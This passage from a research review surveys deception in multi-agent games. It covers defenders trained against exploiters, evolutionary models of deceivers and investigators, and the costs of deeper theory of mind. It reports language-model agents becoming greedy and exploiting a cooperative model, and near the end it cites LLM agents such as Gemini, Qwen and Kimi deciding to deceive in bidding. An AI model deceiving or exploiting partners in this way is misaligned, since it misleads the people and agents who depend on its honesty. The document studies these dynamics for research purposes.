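The guarantees suit two-player zero-sum games because the minimax policy is a sensible fallback and any payoff the opponent gives up goes to the defender. Neither reason holds for games in general. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can guarantee itself only zero, so guaranteeing at least that amount is of little use.

Strict safety can also rule out cooperation. Suppose that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. A player can guarantee itself 1 a round by defecting. Cooperating risks getting 0, so a player whose account starts at zero is never allowed to cooperate first. If both players follow this rule, each earns 1 a round forever instead of 3. Letting each player fall 1 point below its guaranteed total would be enough to make cooperation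 possible. Tit-for-tat never falls further than that, however long the game lasts, because its partner can betray it only once before it responds.

An opponent's mistake may hurt both sides, so it doesn't necessarily give the defender gains that it can risk later. With more than two players, opponents can coordinate against the defender, and an equilibrium strategy may no longer guarantee even the equilibrium payoff.

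It is also not enough for the agents' learning to settle. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda, points out that a learner may reach a Nash equilibrium of the game and still gain by switching to a different learning algorithm. It adds that many combinations of algorithms can be stable, so designers who choose independently may end up with agents that do badly together. This happened in Lee and colleagues' tournament. In chicken, two rival shapers that had trained to exploit naive learners always went straight, Lee and colleagues' own agent did not yield to them, and they mostly crashed.

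The same tournament shows why an agent in such games should aim for a high total score rather than try to beat each opponent. In the prisoner's dilemma, Lee and colleagues' agent scored lower than its opponent in six of eight pairings but still came first overall because it had the highest total.

### Training against deceivers

A designer can also let a defender practise against opponents that try to exploit it. Blumenkamp and Prorok's team of agents recovered after retraining alongside its self-interested member, but this prepared it for only one deceiver. Lee and colleagues trained against a growing pool of opponents. They froze their learning rule and trained an exploiter to maximise its reward against it, letting the exploiter see the agent's current policy before choosing its own. They then added the exploiter to the pool, improved the rule against the enlarged pool, and repeated this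 six times.

In matching pennies, where each round wins or loses 1 point, this cut the rule's exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. Two established shapers also gained less from it. Training against an exploiter that maximises its reward over a whole lifetime is demanding, because the exploiter can lose early matches to influence what the rule learns and gain from it later. But some exploitability remained, even though a learning rule for a two-move game offers far fewer openings than a defender in a rich environment. In a larger coin-collecting game, the trained rule did no shaping and behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning.

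In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) studied language models in three bargaining and cooperation games. The models started out cooperative, but ordinary reinforcement learning made them greedy. They could then exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI that cooperated too readily.

Piche and colleagues then used a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which adds a term to each action's training signal. The term is how much the action helps the partner multiplied by how well the agent itself has been doing. Training therefore favours actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when it has done worse. The agents also practised against earlier versions of themselves so they would not adapt only to their latest partner.

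The resulting agents cooperated with cooperative partners and punished greedy ones. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a naive learner against it, the learner failed to exploit it and moved towards cooperation. This is a better test than most in earlier sections, because the attacker could practise against the finished defender. However, a naive learner is not a skilled deceiver, because it improves in small steps and doesn't plan a long period of false behaviour. By contrast, the attacks on KataGo, which beat even versions trained to resist them, came from opponents trained solely to find such weaknesses.

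This kind of practice also requires knowing the other agent's rewards, which a defender won't know when it meets a stranger. Advantage Alignment uses the partner's rewards only during training. Lee and colleagues calculated exact rewards while training their rule, which is easy for a small game with known payoffs. A designer who doesn't know what a future deceiver will want has to guess its rewards, and the defender then learns to resist only deceptions that would increase those guessed rewards.

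## Whether deception and deeper reasoning spread in a population

A defender that can resist any one deceiver may still die out in a population where agents copy the highest scorers. Suppose that an agent loses 1 point by checking a partner's claim and 10 points by believing a lie. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 10% of partners lie. Once enough agents check, lying is no longer worthwhile and liars become rare. Agents that skip the check then score higher, the checkers disappear, and lying becomes worthwhile again. Deep reasoning has the same weakness, because it takes time and computation even when nobody is lying. The deceivers can also learn to reason more deeply.

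### An arms race in depth

Sarkadi's Evolutionary Deception Game, introduced in *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind*, simulates societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, using different depths of theory of mind. Investigators dominate deceivers only if they reason one level deeper. Deceivers can regain the advantage by reasoning more deeply themselves, so dominance passes back and forth. Social learning and population size also affect which strategy dominates.

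Deception therefore drives the society towards higher levels of reasoning, but these don't end deception. A level 2 investigator defends well against level 1 deceivers but poorly against level 2 deceivers. The sceptical sellers and deceptive buyers in the shop alternated in a similar way, although each extra level made less difference.

### Three strategies that chase one another

A simpler model, the Deceiver's Game X, leaves out depth of reasoning and shows how the payoffs produce a cycle. Sarkadi and Lewis published it in 2024, and *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) extends it to networks. In the game, deceivers try to give others false beliefs. Truth-tellers are honest and check nothing. Investigators are honest and give up some of their payoff to check what others tell them.

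The payoffs measure each agent's advantage over its partner, so one side's gain is the other's loss. A deceiver gains $\beta-\theta$ against a truth-teller, where $\beta$ is the benefit of a successful deception and $\theta$ is the cost of deceiving. A truth-teller gains $\gamma$ against an investigator, because only the investigator bears the cost of checking, $\gamma$. A deceiver gets $\gamma-\theta$ against an investigator, which is a loss if $\theta$ is greater than $\gamma$. Two agents with the same strategy each get 0. The table uses Song and colleagues' values of 0.5 for $\beta$ and 0.25 for $\gamma$.

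| Cost of deceiving, θ | Deceiver against truth-teller | Deceiver against investigator | Truth-teller against investigator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Deceivers beat both others |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.25 | Each strategy beats one other |
| 0.6 | −0.10 | −0.35 | 0.25 | Truth-tellers beat both others |

Strategies spread by imitation. An agent compares its total payoff, $P_i$, with that of a randomly chosen neighbour, $P_j$, and copies the neighbour's strategy with probability

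$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(P_i-P_j)/0.1}}$$

The agent copies its neighbour 88% of the time if the neighbour earned 0.2 more than it did, and 12% of the time if the neighbour earned 0.2 less.

When $\theta$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, the model works like rock-paper-scissors. Deceivers spread among truth-tellers, investigators spread among deceivers, and truth-tellers spread among investigators because they save the cost of checking. In a population where everyone meets everyone, the payoffs imply that all three strategies earn the same when their shares are

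$$\text{deceivers}=\frac{\gamma}{\beta},\qquad \text{truth-tellers}=\frac{\theta-\gamma}{\beta},\qquad \text{investigators}=\frac{\beta-\theta}{\beta}$$

With $\theta$ at 0.4, this balance point is 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators. Raising the cost of deceiving to 0.45 leaves deceivers at 50%, while truth-tellers replace half of the investigators. Cutting the cost of checking from 0.25 to 0.1 reduces deceivers to 20%. The share of deceivers rises if investigators have to keep reasoning more deeply to catch them, as in Sarkadi's arms race, and the extra depth raises the cost of checking.

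*Costly hide and seek pays* (2014) reports similarly surprising results in a prisoner's dilemma where some defectors pretend to be cooperative. Identifying defectors more reliably did not always help cooperators, and deceivers sometimes did better when deception carried a payoff penalty. Both effects also arose because the strategies dominated one another in a cycle.

Song and colleagues added a penalty for exposed deceivers, $\epsilon$, but it did not stop the cycle or stabilise truth-telling. The likely reason is that the printed formula gives a deceiver $(\gamma-\theta)(1-\epsilon)$ against an investigator, so whenever the deceiver loses, a larger $\epsilon$ makes its loss smaller. With $\theta$ at 0.4 and $\epsilon$ at 0.8, the loss shrinks from 0.15 to 0.03, and the balance point moves to 66% deceivers and 8% truth-tellers.

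### Adding agents that never change

Song and colleagues tested whether adding honest agents that never change strategy reduces deception. They placed 900 agents on three kinds of network: a square lattice, where each agent had four neighbours; scale-free networks, where agents had about four links on average, but a few had many more; and a fully connected population. They fixed a random share of agents as truth-tellers or as investigators, and let the rest imitate one another. They set $\theta$ to 0.4 and averaged the results from the end of 20 long runs.

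| Network | Committed truth-tellers: highest share of deceivers | Committed share at that point | Committed investigators: highest share of other truth-tellers | Committed share at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 85.1% | 13% | 66.0% | 29% |
| Scale-free | 88.8% | 2% | 74.1% | 1% |
| Fully connected | 70.0% | 30% | 80.0% | 20% |

Committed truth-tellers made deception more common because they ensured that deceivers always had someone to deceive. Committed investigators made deception less common. On the scale-free networks, 18 truth-tellers or 9 investigators were enough to produce the largest effect.

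In the fully connected population, the payoffs predict where both peaks occur. Deceivers earn more than investigators whenever truth-tellers exceed 30% of the population, so if committed truth-tellers alone exceed that share, the investigators die out and every agent that can still change ends up deceiving. Truth-tellers earn more than deceivers whenever investigators exceed 20%, so if committed investigators alone exceed that share, the deceivers die out and the remaining agents can avoid the cost of checking.

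Song and colleagues found that the effects weakened when they added more committed agents, and they conclude that designers should choose the number carefully rather than maximise it. But part of this decline may be an artefact of how the percentages were calculated. The paper describes them as shares of the agents that can change strategy, yet the peaks of 70% and 80% exactly match the share of the whole population left after subtracting the committed 30% and 20%. If the percentages are shares of the whole population, they must fall as the committed share grows, even if every other agent behaves the same way. This can't explain the result on scale-free networks, where the effect fell and then rose again when the committed share was near 30%.

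The investigators in this model never make mistakes, and they would be less useful if they sometimes accused honest agents. The researchers placed them at random, so placing them where deceivers had many victims might make them more useful.

### Caring about doing better than others

The payoffs in the Deceiver's Game X reward an agent for its lead over its partner. This matters because, according to Song and colleagues, Sarkadi and Lewis found deception to be evolutionarily stable only when agents care about doing better than others, and not when they care solely about their own payoff. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread.

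Suppose a lie lowers the liar's score by 2 points and its victim's by 5. When two liars meet, each loses 7 points. When an honest agent meets a liar, the honest agent loses 5 and the liar loses 2. If agents count only their own points, honesty can spread in a population of liars, because losing 5 points is better than losing 7. If they count their lead over their partner, honesty can't spread, because an honest agent ends up 3 points behind a liar, while two liars stay level. This holds even though everyone would be 7 points better off if all were honest.

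Self-interested agents can still deceive. The buyer in the shop feinted because doing so raised its own total. A reward based on rank or margin of victory also encourages lies that earn the liar nothing. A designer can avoid adding this incentive by rewarding agents only for their own results, but selection can reintroduce the comparison. If a designer tests two agents together and keeps the one with the higher score, the liar above survives with −2 and the honest agent is discarded.

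Song and colleagues think it is probably impossible to deter deceivers that will harm others at their own expense. Against such deceivers, the threat of refusal in the ultimatum game would weaken but not disappear. Against the anomaly detector with loose reward limits, a sender that stays within the limits keeps 5.1 units more than one that sticks to its original plan, but its lead over the receiver is only 1.2 units larger. A sender that cares only about its lead therefore has much less to lose by sticking to its original plan.

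### What each extra level earns

Deeper reasoning can spread only if it earns enough to cover its cost. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) measured the gains in four zero-sum games: rock-paper-scissors, two versions with five moves, and a bidding game. In the bidding game, each player has five tokens worth 1 to 5, uses each once, and wins a round by playing the higher token. (The study starts its count at 0, so its first-order theory of mind is level 0 here.)

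The level −1 agents predict an opponent from its past moves. Deeper agents also predict what they would do in the opponent's position, and rely more on whichever depth of reasoning has predicted well so far. Each agent played repeatedly against an opponent one level below it.

Agents at levels 0 and 1 clearly beat their opponents. In the bidding game, where scores ran from −1 to 1, the level 1 agent's average score was 0.13 lower than the level 0 agent's. The level 2 agent barely won, and its average exceeded 0.1 only when its opponent did not learn. The level 3 agent gained no advantage in this game, and in the rock-paper-scissors games the result depended mostly on which player learned faster.

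Having more moves to choose from did not remove this limit, which De Weerd and colleagues attribute to the opponent's confusion. A level 1 agent falls back on simpler play when none of its predictions work against a level 2 agent. When the level 2 agent tries to exploit that, the level 1 agent recognises the attempt and changes strategy again. This constant switching makes the level 1 agent hard to predict.

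A shallow defender could deliberately be unpredictable. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where two different moves beat each move, deeper reasoning earned less because opponents were harder to predict. De Weerd and colleagues suggest that an agent could protect itself by choosing each move with a probability proportional to its expected payoff, instead of always choosing the move with the highest.

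Deeper theory of mind helps more when circumstances keep changing. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) had two negotiators compete to trade coloured chips with a third player, who accepted the better offer or rejected both. Players needed chips of particular colours to cross a board, and reaching the goal was worth 50 points. The table shows how many points a negotiator gained through trade against a level −1 rival.

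| Setting | Level −1 negotiator | Level 0 negotiator |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, chips and goals every game | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| New board, chips and goals every game | 0 | 22.0 |

The level −1 negotiator had 1,000 practice games, but there are about $3\times10^{17}$ possible boards, so it never learned which offers suited a new one and asked for every chip. The level 0 negotiator could work out what the other player needed. Levels 1 and 2 added smaller gains, and level 3 added no significant gain in any setting.

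These gains shrink when rivals also reason more deeply. On the unchanging board, two level −1 negotiators gained about 15 points each and the third player gained 21.4. Two level 1 negotiators competed by making better offers, so they gained 14.4 each and the third player gained 28.1. A negotiator that stayed at level −1 would still have done worse than a level 0 negotiator facing the same rival. Deeper reasoning can therefore spread among negotiators even if it leaves them no better off as a group.

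### Whether deeper reasoners survive

An agent can make better deals and still die out if it takes too long to make them. In *The Evolution of Theory of Mind in a Simulated Population*, a master's thesis at the University of Groningen, Berends (2024) put 60 agents in an arena, 20 each at levels −1, 0 and 1. They had to trade to collect four resources. At regular intervals, any agent without enough of each resource died, and a copy of a random survivor usually replaced it. In 2% of cases, the new agent's level was chosen at random.

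Agents at levels 0 and 1 generally gained more per trade, but the level −1 agents were the only ones left at the end of the vast majority of runs. Negotiations between two deeper agents lasted up to eight rounds longer than those involving a level −1 agent, and many ended without a deal. Letting agents remember past partners helped the deeper ones a little.

The thesis shows that slow reasoning can cancel out the benefit of better deals, but it doesn't show how often this would happen elsewhere. Berends warns that the deeper agents often repeated the same offers because of how the model set their confidence, and that this repetition may have caused much of the delay. The design also prevented a useful deception. Each agent produced one resource and always held the maximum amount of it, so its partner could easily guess which one it was. A level 1 agent therefore could not mislead its partner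 by asking for that resource, so the experiment provides little evidence about how deceivers would fare.

Limited depth of reasoning can evolve even if deeper reasoning takes no extra resources. According to *Theory of Mind* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014), sophisticated agents lack the information to exploit simpler ones fully, and cooperation favours lower levels of reasoning. *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024) studies the centipede game, in which players take turns either to stop and take the larger share of a growing pot or to pass it on. Limited reasoning flourished there if agents sometimes made reasoning mistakes and higher gains tempted them to wait. *The Evolution of "Theory of Mind"* (Monte, Robalino and Robson, 2012) finds that theory of mind has a sharp advantage when agents keep meeting new strategic situations, which fits the results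 for changing boards.

### Whether defenders or deceivers gain more

The arms race suggests that deception should keep pushing defenders to reason more deeply. Alon contrasts this with his finding that reasoning too deeply harms the agent. In the ultimatum game, the extra depth helped the receiver only if enough senders were deceivers. In a population, a successful defence could make deceivers so rare that the defence was no longer worth having.

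Deceivers gain more from deeper reasoning when their victims can't learn from earlier lies. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) assumes that a deceiver can use a different deception against each lower level of reasoning, and that its victim can't correct the resulting false belief by Bayes' rule. The argument for this assumption is that deceivers tell different stories, so a victim sees too few examples of any one story to learn from it. If deception were weaker, higher levels should have less of an advantage. Defenders should therefore do better where deceivers repeat themselves and agents can share records of past lies.

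Selection can also favour deception in agents built on language models. *Evolving Deception* (2026) examines the private reflections such agents wrote before bidding. When selection favoured neither honesty nor deception, Gemini decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. When selection favoured deception, the agents mostly refined their existing lies. Selecting for honesty led Qwen to decide to stop deceiving about 90% of the time, but Kimi only about 60%, and Kimi still chose to deceive in about 30% of cases.
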